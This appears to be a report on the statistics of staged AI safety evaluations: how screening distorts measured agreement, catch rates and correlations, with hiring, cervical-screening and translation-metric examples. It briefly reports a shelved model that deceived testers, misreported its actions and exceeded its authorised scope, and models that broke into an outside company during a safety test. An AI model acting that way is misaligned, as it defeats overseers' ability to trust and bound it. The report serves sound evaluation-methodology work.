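# Correcting for pre-filtering when judging the value of later-stage AI safety evaluations

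## How are AI safety evaluations staged, and which cases never reach the later stage?

Developers, governments and independent organisations run AI safety evaluations to find out whether an AI model can do dangerous things, such as helping someone build a weapon, and whether it tends to deceive its users or exceed its instructions. Some evaluations are cheap automated question sets, while others take specialists weeks. Few organisations can afford to run the expensive evaluations on every model, so they often work in stages, starting with a cheap evaluation and using its results to decide which models, or which of a model's outputs, to examine more closely.

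Staging saves money, but it leaves some cases with only the cheap evaluation's result. Anyone who later asks how well the cheap and expensive evaluations agree, or how much the expensive one contributed, has both results only for a selected group of cases, which can differ greatly from the whole.

In this report, the *screen* is the earlier evaluation, whose result decides which cases go on to the *later evaluation*. The cases that go on are the *admitted cases*, whether they were selected for high or low scores. The *unfiltered population* is every case that reached the screen, and the *admitted share* is the fraction of those cases that were admitted. The *criterion* is the outcome that evaluators want to predict, such as harmful behaviour in real use.

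Employers face the same problem in hiring. A company that tests all its applicants and hires the top scorers sees job performance only for the people it hired. Because the low scorers are missing when it compares test scores with job performance, the test tends to look less useful than it was for choosing among the applicants. Personnel psychologists have worked on this problem for about a century, and they have formulas that use data on the people hired to estimate how test scores would relate to job performance among all applicants. The applicants correspond to the unfiltered population, the entry test to the screen, the people hired to the admitted cases, and job performance to the criterion. If the company also interviews the top scorers before deciding whom to hire, the interview corresponds to a later evaluation.

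### Cheap tests and expensive tests

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and emerging technology, distinguishes tests of a model's outputs from tests of what happens when people use the model. Output tests include capability tests, which check whether the model can do a particular task, and benchmarks, which grade every model on the same fixed set of questions. Tests of use include red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, in which testers attempt a task with and without the model and researchers compare the results. Many of these measures are proxies. Nobody carries out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so even the most expensive evaluation usually doesn't measure the real-world outcome itself.

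Evaluations differ greatly in the labor and money they require. A benchmark runs unattended, while an uplift study needs human participants, whose skills vary. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' own expertise mattered more to their success than access to a language model did. Cybersecurity tests have become expensive because the routine ones are now too easy for strong models. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says that a harder test would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some outside testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks.

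Starting with inexpensive evaluations is therefore the obvious design, even for small developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers these developers a template policy, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which begins with "preliminary, low-cost evaluations" and a threshold for general capability. Thresholds for specific hazards appear in the part on frontier models.

### Dangerous-capability testing: high scorers go on

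In tests of whether a model could do serious damage, a high score is a warning sign, and the models that score high go on to the expensive tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets out the steps most clearly. It defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research.

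Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs a full assessment built around what it calls early warning evaluations. Google sets the alert threshold for these evaluations so that a model reaches it before the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and brings in internal and external experts "as needed".

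Later versions of the same model face another screen before any of these steps. Google checks whether the version has gained materially in capability, based on factors such as its size, provenance and scores on general benchmarks. It may add light-weight versions of the early warning evaluations. A new full assessment follows only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google compares the version with the last checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that went through a full assessment. This is sensible, because comparing each version only with the one before could let a long series of small improvements through unexamined. A version that stops at this check has some benchmark scores and perhaps a few light-weight results, but no results from the later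 steps to compare them with.

Google's alert threshold is also flexible. Google may base it on expert opinion and other information as well as test results. If the later evaluation shows that a model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, Google may move the threshold, which changes the screen for later models.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI similarly pairs a growing suite of automated evaluations with expert-led "deep dives". The *Preparedness Framework* itself explains that automation is needed for testing to keep up with more frequent releases. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the automated tests as cheap and the deep dives as rigorous and less frequent.

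A model called Astra went through such a sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold because, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI gave that rating. OpenAI ran the additional evaluations because the early results were alarming, and without such results it would not have had that reason to run them. The framework may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August,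 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising it.

Anthropic now uses a looser trigger. Its original policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, but the company substantially rewrote it in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it adds a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a test score. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model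 has crossed a risk threshold.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows a lighter evaluation for models similar to ones a developer has already assessed. Screening by similarity depends partly on judgement, and the models that miss the full evaluation are those that looked similar to earlier ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the EU code and California's law, with the Preparedness Framework still as the foundation.

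### Alignment and safeguard testing: only what looks safe goes on

In AI safety evaluation, a bad result at the screening stage keeps a model out of the next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. Researchers first contain a model in isolated environments while they develop it. They then test its alignment, the degree to which it behaves as its developers and users intend, and watch it closely while staff use it internally. Once the public has the model, they protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three types of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which is deliberate stress-testing of the model's alignment. Evidence from public use can come only from models that did well enough in the earlier stages to be released.

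GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the later stage. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users.

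Suppose a university group wants to know whether its honesty test agrees with OpenAI's internal ones, and runs it on every publicly available OpenAI model. The sample includes GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, but not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the few models that could have shown whether the university's test detects what OpenAI's tests detected. OpenAI found every model in the sample acceptable. Successors to GPT-6.1 Astra may join the sample later, after OpenAI has worked on making them safer.

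An evaluator with private access before release might see such a model. Developers grant that access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Some evaluators want third-party testing to happen during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for this because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, during a safety test. Earlier testing would also have a statistical benefit, since outsiders would see models before the release decision filtered any out.

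Published risk reports can select both for models that looked safe enough to release and for internal models that looked unusually risky. Anthropic's reports cover all its publicly deployed models, plus internal models that it judges could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of the models in an earlier report. They omit unremarkable models that Anthropic never released, unless the company chooses to include them.

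Safeguards filter individual outputs in the same way. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifier guards, which are separate systems that detect and block dangerous content. A red-teamer who attacks the finished product sees only the answers that the guards let through, and cannot tell whether the model itself would have refused in the blocked cases. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the guards, so they see the model's answers without this filter, but they are not typical users and their requests are unlikely to be typical either.

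The mistakes that stay hidden depend on which models the screen sends to the later stage. If a capability screen rates a dangerous model as harmless, the model never gets the expert assessment, and the mistake can come to light only in some other way, most likely in use. If an alignment screen makes the same mistake, the model goes on to the later evaluation, which may catch it. False alarms work the opposite way. Experts who examine a model that scored high on a capability screen can conclude that it is less dangerous than it looked, but a company that shelves a harmless model because of a faulty alignment test will seldom discover the mistake.

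### Models as cases and outputs as cases

A filtered set of models needs very different statistics from a filtered set of outputs, mostly because it is much smaller. If a developer finished a new model every month and a screen admitted a third of them, four would reach the later stage in a year. Almost any pattern can appear by chance among four models. Google tests various checkpoints of the same model, which yields more cases, but they are closely related. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, which yields fewer cases.

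Model outputs number in the millions, and the bad ones are hard to find because they are rare. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses recent real conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. The company does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, ten million messages contain about 50 instances. Suppose a screen sends one message in a hundred to human reviewers and catches half of the 50. The reviewers read 100,000 messages and find 25 instances. The other 25 are among the 9.9 million messages that nobody reads, and someone reading those at random would have to read about 400,000, on average, for each instance found.

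A developer can go back to the missing cases if it still has them. If it keeps logs, it can have someone read a rejected message years later. OpenAI could presumably still run any test it liked on GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders need the company's help to do either.

### The statistics behind the comparison

Some evaluations produce scores and others produce verdicts, and each type has its own measures of agreement.

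The *standard deviation* is the basic measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Computing it means squaring each score's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Five models that score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a screen have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.

*Correlation*, written *r*, describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. To calculate *r*, we multiply each case's difference from the average on one test by its difference from the average on the other, average these products, and divide by both standard deviations.

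Suppose that the same five models score 35, 30, 55, 65 and 60 on the later evaluation. The correlation between the two tests is then 0.86. Now let only the top three on the screen go on. Among them the standard deviation of the screen's scores is about 8, and the correlation is 0.50, although every model has the same scores as before. The narrower spread is called *range restriction*. (Three models are far too few to show how large the effect usually is, and with other numbers the correlation could even have gone up.)

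Verdicts of "harmful" or "harmless" require other measures. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 outputs. Its rows show the screen's verdict, and its columns show the verdict of a later evaluation that is assumed to cover every output and always be right.

| Screen's verdict | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| "Harmless" | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

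*Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases that a test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce. The two tests in the table agree on 890 outputs, or 89%, but much of that agreement could be chance because most outputs are harmless. If each test assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions, both would label 17% × 10% = 1.7% of outputs "harmful" and 83% × 90% = 74.7% "harmless", for 76.4% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

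In practice the later evaluation would cover only one row of the table. If the screen sends alarming outputs to reviewers, they see the 170 outputs in the upper row, 47% of which are harmful. If the screen blocks those outputs instead, testers of the finished product see the lower row, where about one output in 42 is harmful.

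## When does a filtered sample need correcting?

A *correction* uses the results for admitted cases to estimate what the later evaluation would have found in the unfiltered population. A developer can decide whether its second check is worth the money without a correction, by counting what that check catches. But that count is not enough to decide whether to remove the first check, because the second check would then receive many cases that the first one used to stop.

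### A worked example

Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs. An automatic screen stops 900 of them, and the other 100 go on to human reviewers, who carry out the later evaluation. As an experiment, the developer also has the reviewers judge the 900 stopped outputs, without telling them the screen's verdicts. The reviewers catch 800 of the 1,000, but the screen had already stopped 770 of those.

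| | Reviewers catch | Reviewers miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen stops | 770 | 130 | 900 |
| Screen lets through | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The table leaves out harmless outputs, so it says nothing about false alarms.

The reviewers add 30 catches to the screen's 900. They caught 80% of the full 1,000 outputs. If their misses had been independent of the screen's, they would also have caught 80% of the 100 outputs that got past it, adding 80 catches instead of 30. They caught fewer because many of those outputs are hard for people to recognise too. Dangerous instructions written in obscure technical language, for example, might get past both.

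Outside the experiment, the reviewers would see only the 100 outputs in the second row, and the developer would have to estimate the first.

### Five decisions

The simplest decision is whether to keep the reviewers behind the current screen. This depends only on the outputs the screen admits, so the relevant figure is the 30 harmful outputs the reviewers catch, and it needs no correction. If the reviewers cost $30,000, the developer pays $1,000 per harmful output caught and can decide whether that is worth paying. It doesn't matter how the reviewers would have judged the other 900 outputs, because the screen stops those.

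The other four decisions depend on cases that the reviewers don't normally see.

If the developer is considering dropping the screen, the relevant figure is the 800 harmful outputs that reviewers would catch on their own. They would miss 200, while the two stages together miss 70. Someone who knew only the reviewers' 30% catch rate on cases that pass the screen would expect them to miss 700.

The developer might also swap the order. The reviewers would then stop 800 outputs, and the screen would stop 130 of the remaining 200. The total would still be 930, provided that the order didn't affect either stage's verdicts. But the reviewers would have to read ten times as many harmful outputs, as well as all the harmless ones that the screen used to stop. The screen's catch rate would also fall from 90% to 65%, even though the screen itself had not changed. The developer needs the first row of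 the table to predict any of these effects.

To judge how redundant the two tests are, the developer has to compare the 30 outputs that the reviewers added with the 80 they would have added if their misses had been independent of the screen's. The gap of 50 shows how much the two tests' misses overlap. (Cohen's kappa for the table is 0.38; independence would give 0.) The second row alone doesn't show the overlap, because the screen gave every output in it the same verdict. *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, which gives advice on studies of medical tests, suggests that researchers report strong correlations between tests and discuss whether to omit one. That decision also depends on how serious the extra catches are. If the 30 include instructions for a biological weapon, the developer may want to keep the reviewers however much the tests overlap.

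Finally, the developer may want to predict how the reviewers will perform after the screen or the incoming cases change. Google, for instance, may move its alert threshold. Suppose our developer loosens its screen to stop 800 harmful outputs instead of 900, so the reviewers now receive 200. If the 100 extra outputs are typical of the 900 that the screen used to stop, the reviewers will catch about 86 of them, since they caught 770 of those 900. With the original 30, that makes 116 of 200, or 58%. Applying the old 30% rate would give 60 catches, and applying the 80% rate would give 160. Even 116 may be too high, because the old screen only just stopped the extra outputs, and they may be harder to recognise than most.

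A change in the incoming cases is harder to correct for. If users find a new way to disguise harmful requests, the whole table could be out of date, including the first row. A correction can account for cases the screen removed in the past, but it can't show how reviewers will handle a kind of output that is new to both stages.

Medical researchers face similar choices when they introduce a new test. *Comparative accuracy*, a *BMJ* article, argues that knowing the test's future role helps researchers choose the best accuracy measure. It distinguishes three roles, which *Targeted test evaluation* defines in more detail. An "add-on" test follows an existing test to improve accuracy, as the reviewers do now. A "replacement" test takes the existing test's place, as the reviewers would if the developer dropped the screen. A "triage" test comes first and determines who gets the existing test, as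 the reviewers would if the developer swapped the order.

The result also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Our developer stops an output if either stage flags it, so it stops 930. If it required both stages to flag an output, it would stop 770, fewer than the screen stops alone. It might still prefer that rule, because it would block fewer harmless outputs. Dangerous-capability testing works somewhat like this when a company asks experts to confirm an alarming score before it acts. In hiring, too, *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017) found settings in which the benefit of a second test disappears when employers replace the most predictive weighting of the two scores with simpler methods, such as successive hurdles.

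### Misusing the 80% and the 30%

The reviewers' 80% catch rate is correct, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the screen. Of the 100 harmful outputs that get past the screen, the reviewers catch 30, and 70 reach users. If the developer reports that its screen stops 90% of harmful outputs and that its reviewers catch 80%, a reader might reasonably conclude that the reviewers catch 80 of those 100 and that only 20 reach users. The reader would also expect each extra catch to cost $375, when it costs $1,000.

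The opposite mistake is to quote the 30% rate among admitted cases as the reviewers' general accuracy. Another developer, with no screen, might then turn down reviewers who would have caught 80% of its harmful outputs. The psychologist Cyril Burt criticised a version of this mistake as a "time-honoured fallacy" when people judged an entrance exam by how well it ranked the students who had passed it (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017, *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*).

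The two rates can rank evaluations differently, so a developer choosing between evaluations can't substitute one rate for the other. A second team of reviewers might catch only 500 of the 1,000 outputs, but 60 of the 100 that get past the screen. This team would be much worse than the first if it worked alone, but twice as useful behind this screen. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) draws the same distinction in hiring. A test of social skill may predict performance differently among people already selected for job knowledge than it would if the employer used the test alone. The authors call these "two very different correlations".

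Cervical screening provides a real table of this kind. *HPV, Cytology, and Cotest Cervical Cancer Screening and the Risk of Precancer* (Gottschlich, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 8,078 women in British Columbia who had two tests: a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and cytology, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix. Doctors found precancers in 100 of the women during up to ten years of follow-up. Both tests had been abnormal in 44 of these women, only the HPV test in 38, only cytology in 3, and neither in 15.

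Cytology therefore flagged 47 of the 100 precancers, but only 3 of the 18 that the HPV test missed. If its misses had been independent of the HPV test's, it would have flagged 8 or 9 of those 18. The 47 matters to a clinic that has no HPV test, while the 3 matters to a clinic deciding whether to add cytology to HPV testing. Gottschlich and colleagues were considering the second decision, and concluded that adding cytology may bring little benefit for its cost. The 15 precancers that both tests missed may be an undercount, because women with two normal results went back to routine screening while the others went straight to a closer examination. If more precancers were found among the women with two normal results, cytology's share of those the HPV test missed would be even lower than 3 in 18.

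### Should developers always report corrected figures?

Many personnel psychologists would correct routinely. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology recommends routine correction, and they argue that corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones even when the correction's assumptions don't fully hold. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, a study of medical students, notes that the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* also include such corrections. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that without them, researchers can reach disappointing conclusions about a useful test just because a school was very selective.

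Another reason to correct is to compare developers fairly. Two developers might receive the same 1,000 harmful outputs and employ equally good reviewers. One has the strict screen from the example, and its reviewers catch 30% of what they see. The other has the looser screen, and its reviewers catch 58%. A regulator that compared these rates would think the second developer had better reviewers. A perfect correction would give 80% for both.

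*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) makes this argument for the US armed forces. The services and their training programmes differ in how strictly they select recruits, so Dunbar and Linn say corrections are needed as much for comparability as for precision. They examined how well aptitude tests predicted final grades in nine Marine Corps clerical courses. The correlation was 0.25 in one administrative course and 0.20 in a finance records course. When corrected using the test scores of a national sample of young people, the correlations rose to 0.44 and 0.65. The tests had looked slightly less useful for the finance course because its trainees had unusually similar scores.

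The same example also shows what is wrong with the corrected figures. The national sample included people whose scores would have kept them out of the armed forces, so it did not represent the people the Marine Corps was considering for training as finance clerks. When Dunbar and Linn approximated the effect of removing the lowest 20%, the corrected correlations fell from 0.44 to 0.36 and from 0.65 to 0.57. The finance course still had the higher correlation, but the size of each figure depended on the choice of whom to include.

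This problem had already caused a dispute over the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service used to refer people to jobs. John Hunter, who analysed the tests for the service, had no data on who applied for each job, so he corrected for range restriction by treating the entire US workforce as the applicant pool for every job. His correction raised modest correlations by about 25%. In *GATB Validities*, a committee of the National Research Council rejected his assumption, noting that highly educated people tend not to apply for minimum-wage jobs, nor young high school graduates for middle management. The committee agreed that range restriction had some effect, but made no correction because it lacked data on real applicants.

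Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further and advises both researchers and employers not to rely on corrected figures. He argues that these figures describe a world without range restriction or measurement error, while employers have to make decisions in the real one. He also notes that "applicants" could mean everyone who saw the advertisement, everyone who applied, everyone qualified who applied, or only the people the employer seriously considered. Each group has a different spread of scores and so gives a different corrected figure.

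Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, answer that an employer designing a selection system wants to know how well it will predict performance among applicants. They recommend correcting the figure when the necessary information is available and otherwise leaving it uncorrected. Oh and colleagues object that range restriction can be present even when the information needed to correct for it is missing. They would rather start from national data on job applicants and reduce the spread somewhat, because the people who apply for any one job vary less.

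Schoen's objection has some force in AI safety. Our developer has no plan to send reviewers every output, so the reviewers' 80% catch rate describes an arrangement the developer isn't considering. His question about who counts as an applicant also has an equivalent here, because the outputs that reach a screen depend on which requests the model refuses and which users the developer has banned. If two developers each correct to the outputs that reached their own screen, their results will still reflect differences in refusals and bans. To remove those differences, both would have to correct to a common set of outputs, which would be even further from what either one handles in practice.

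But the objection is strongest against someone deciding whether to keep an existing arrangement. A developer that wants to buy an evaluation for use behind a different screen, or without one, needs to know how it performs on cases outside the seller's filtered sample. The developer's decision concerns a real population, even if the seller has never had to make that decision. Dunbar and Linn recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures along with the method of correction, which would let a buyer see how much difference the correction makes.

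A regulator that wants to know which developer protects the public better should compare how many harmful outputs get past both stages, not the reviewers' catch rates. In the example, the developer with the strict screen lets 70 harmful outputs through, and the one with the looser screen lets through about 84. The uncorrected catch rates of 30% and 58% make the second developer look better, and the corrected rates, 80% for both, make the two look equal.

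## How much does filtering weaken the measured correlation between two evaluations?

Catch rates suit evaluations that end in a verdict. When both evaluations produce scores, researchers usually report the correlation between them, which screening normally lowers. For example, if two evaluations correlate at 0.70 across all models, but only the top half on the first go on to the second, the correlation among those models will be about 0.51. It would be about 0.64 if the screen admitted the top 90%, and 0.37 if it admitted the top 10%.

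These figures assume that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the screen's score alone decides which models advance. If other factors also affect which models advance, the correlation can fall further and even turn negative.

### Deriving the formula

Under *explicit selection*, admission depends on one of the two scores in the correlation, here the screen's. Put both evaluations on a scale where the unfiltered population has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the screen's score X, the later evaluation's score Y, and their correlation R. For normally distributed scores,

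Y = RX + E

where E is the part of the later score that the screen's score can't predict. E is unrelated to X, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 1 − R².

Now let the screen admit only the models above some cut-off. Let *u* be the standard deviation of X among the admitted models, divided by its standard deviation in the unfiltered population. The variance of X falls from 1 to u². The variance of E stays at 1 − R², because admission doesn't depend on E. The variance of Y therefore falls to R²u² + 1 − R². The covariance of X and Y, which is the average product of their differences from their averages, falls from R to Ru². Dividing it by the two new standard deviations gives the correlation among admitted models:

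r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)

Karl Pearson introduced the corresponding correction in 1903, according to Dunbar and Linn. It runs the calculation backwards, from r to R.

If the scores are normally distributed, u depends only on the admitted share. The table gives u and the resulting correlation for three values of R.

| Admitted share | u | R = 0.90 | R = 0.70 | R = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
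| 90% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The bell curve is symmetrical, so the table also applies to screens that admit low scorers. An alignment screen that passes only the best-looking 10% of models and a capability screen that passes only the least capable 10% weaken the correlation equally.

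A lenient screen lowers the correlation only slightly, although it can reduce agreement between pass/fail verdicts much more. Weak correlations shrink by a larger fraction than strong ones. When half the models pass the screen, a correlation of 0.90 falls by 13% and one of 0.30 falls by 38%.

Filtering lowers the correlation, but the screen's score still predicts the later score just as accurately. Suppose both evaluations have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.70. Each extra point on the screen predicts 0.7 more points on the later evaluation, with a typical error of about 11 points. Both figures stay the same when only the top half on the screen go on to the later evaluation. The correlation drops because the standard deviation of the later scores falls from 15 points to about 12, which makes an 11-point error larger relative to the spread. A developer that wants to know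 how well a cheap evaluation predicts an expensive one could report the error in points, which this kind of filtering does not change.

The formula also works when u is greater than 1. A researcher who can afford only a few expensive evaluations might run them on the most and least capable models to get a clear contrast. If the researcher took the top tenth and the bottom tenth, a correlation of 0.70 would appear as about 0.87. The way models are selected can therefore make a published correlation too high as well as too low.

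### When something else decides admission

Outside researchers often work with models that someone else filtered. Suppose a university group compares its honesty test with another university's, using only models that OpenAI released. Neither test influenced the release decisions, but OpenAI's internal tests did, and they probably correlate with both. This is *incidental selection*, in which a model's inclusion in the sample depends on a third variable related to both scores.

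Call the third variable Z, and let k = 1 − u² be the fraction of Z's variance that admission removes, with u now measured on Z. When the top half go on, k is about 0.64. With R_xy for the unfiltered correlation between X and Y, and so on for the other pairs, the correlation between X and Y among admitted cases is

r = (R_xy − k R_xz R_yz) / √((1 − k R_xz²)(1 − k R_yz²))

The subtraction in the numerator removes the part of the relationship between X and Y that came from differences in Z.

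Dunbar and Linn illustrated both kinds of selection with simulated scores on a selection test and a measure of job performance. The two correlated at 0.60 among 5,000 simulated people. Keeping only the upper half on the test lowered the correlation to 0.398. (The formula for explicit selection gives 0.412, a difference small enough to be due to chance.) Keeping the upper half on performance instead lowered it to 0.412. Dunbar and Linn then selected on a third variable that correlated at 0.90 with the test and 0.60 with performance. The correlation between test and performance fell to 0.414, so selecting on something that closely resembled the test lowered it about as much as selecting on the test itself.

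But the plots look different. Explicit selection leaves a sharp edge where the scores stop. In the plot for incidental selection, the only sign of filtering is that the scores are less spread out. Without the unfiltered scores for comparison, a researcher could easily mistake the sample for an unfiltered one.

Incidental selection can also make the better of two tests look like the worse one. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, the test that decides admission correlates with the criterion at 0.50, and a second test, which plays no part in admission, correlates with it at 0.45. The two tests correlate with each other at 0.50.

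| Admitted share | Correlation of the screen with the criterion | Correlation of the second test with the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Filtering affects the screen more than the second test because it directly narrows the spread of the screen's scores. When 10% pass, the standard deviation of the screen's scores falls to 41% of its original value, while that of the second test's scores falls only to 89%.

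Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace its screen, and compares both the current screen and the proposed one with experts' ratings of the models that the current screen sent on. This comparison is biased against the current screen. In Dunbar and Linn's example, a developer whose screen sent on half its models would replace the better screen with the worse one.

### How unrelated scores come to look opposed

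If scores on two tests are independent and a developer releases only the models whose total score is in the top half, the two scores correlate at about −0.47 among the released models.

A model with a poor score on one test can reach the top half only with a good score on the other. Models with two poor scores are therefore missing, and among the rest, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

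Each test correlates with the total at 0.71, so the numerator in the general formula is 0 − 0.64 × 0.71 × 0.71, or −0.32. The denominator is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, so the measured correlation is −0.32 / 0.68, or −0.47.

Filtering by total score also weakens the measured correlation between tests that are related. If two tests correlate at 0.47 among all models, their correlation will be about zero among the top half. If they correlate at 0.70 among all models, the correlation falls to 0.35 in the top half and to about −0.02 in the top tenth. Selecting the top tenth on one test alone would lower it only to 0.37.

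Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox or collider bias. According to *Taming Entanglement* (2025), the first name comes from Joseph Berkson, who identified the effect in the 1940s, though Sewall Wright had described it decades earlier. It arises in hiring when an employer selects people on a combination of tests and someone later measures the correlation between those tests among the people hired. Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007) address that case in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*.

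In a strict sequence of stages, the later evaluation can't have this effect, because models are screened before they have a score on it. The risk is greater when someone looks back at several tests that all counted towards a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after weighing several aspects of its behaviour. If a company accepts weak honesty in a model that reliably stays within its authorised scope, or the reverse, its released models could show a trade-off between the two that doesn't exist among the models it trained. Studying only the top of a leaderboard that ranks models by average score creates the same problem.

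### Translation systems and leaderboards

Machine translation researchers observed this kind of drop in 2019. The annual Conference on Machine Translation compares human ratings with automatic metrics, which score translations cheaply. Across all the translation systems, the leading metrics' correlations with human ratings were as high as 0.9. The organisers then ranked the systems by human rating and recalculated the correlation for smaller and smaller groups of the best ones. In 7 of 18 language pairs, the correlation declined and was near zero or negative by the time only four systems were left, so the metrics seemed to fail on the systems that researchers most wanted to compare.

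Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, doubted this reading. The organisers' method reduced the number of systems as it raised their quality, so Mathur and colleagues kept the number fixed and moved a window of four or eight systems up the ranking. They found no consistent trend with quality. For German to English, the widely used metric BLEU correlated perfectly with human ratings on the systems ranked second to fifth, but when the window moved up one place to the top four, the correlation was −1. A typical language pair had only 10 to 15 systems, so Mathur and colleagues concluded that there wasn't enough data to say whether metrics are less reliable for good systems.

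They also showed that the high correlations across all systems depended heavily on a few very bad ones. The English-to-German competition had 22 systems, two of them outliers. Without those two, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81, and that of another metric, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given a very bad system a low score, but its scores were almost useless for comparing the others. Outliers can also lower a correlation. For Gujarati to English, removing one raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

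The reply is compatible with range restriction. Mathur and colleagues suggest that correlations may be low in some subsets because the systems are so close in quality. According to the formula, if a metric truly correlates with human ratings at 0.90, selecting the best 4 of 15 systems should lower the correlation to about 0.72, which is still far from zero. But with only four systems, roughly one such sample in twelve would show a negative correlation by chance. The competition tested many metrics on 18 language pairs, so some negative results were to be expected.

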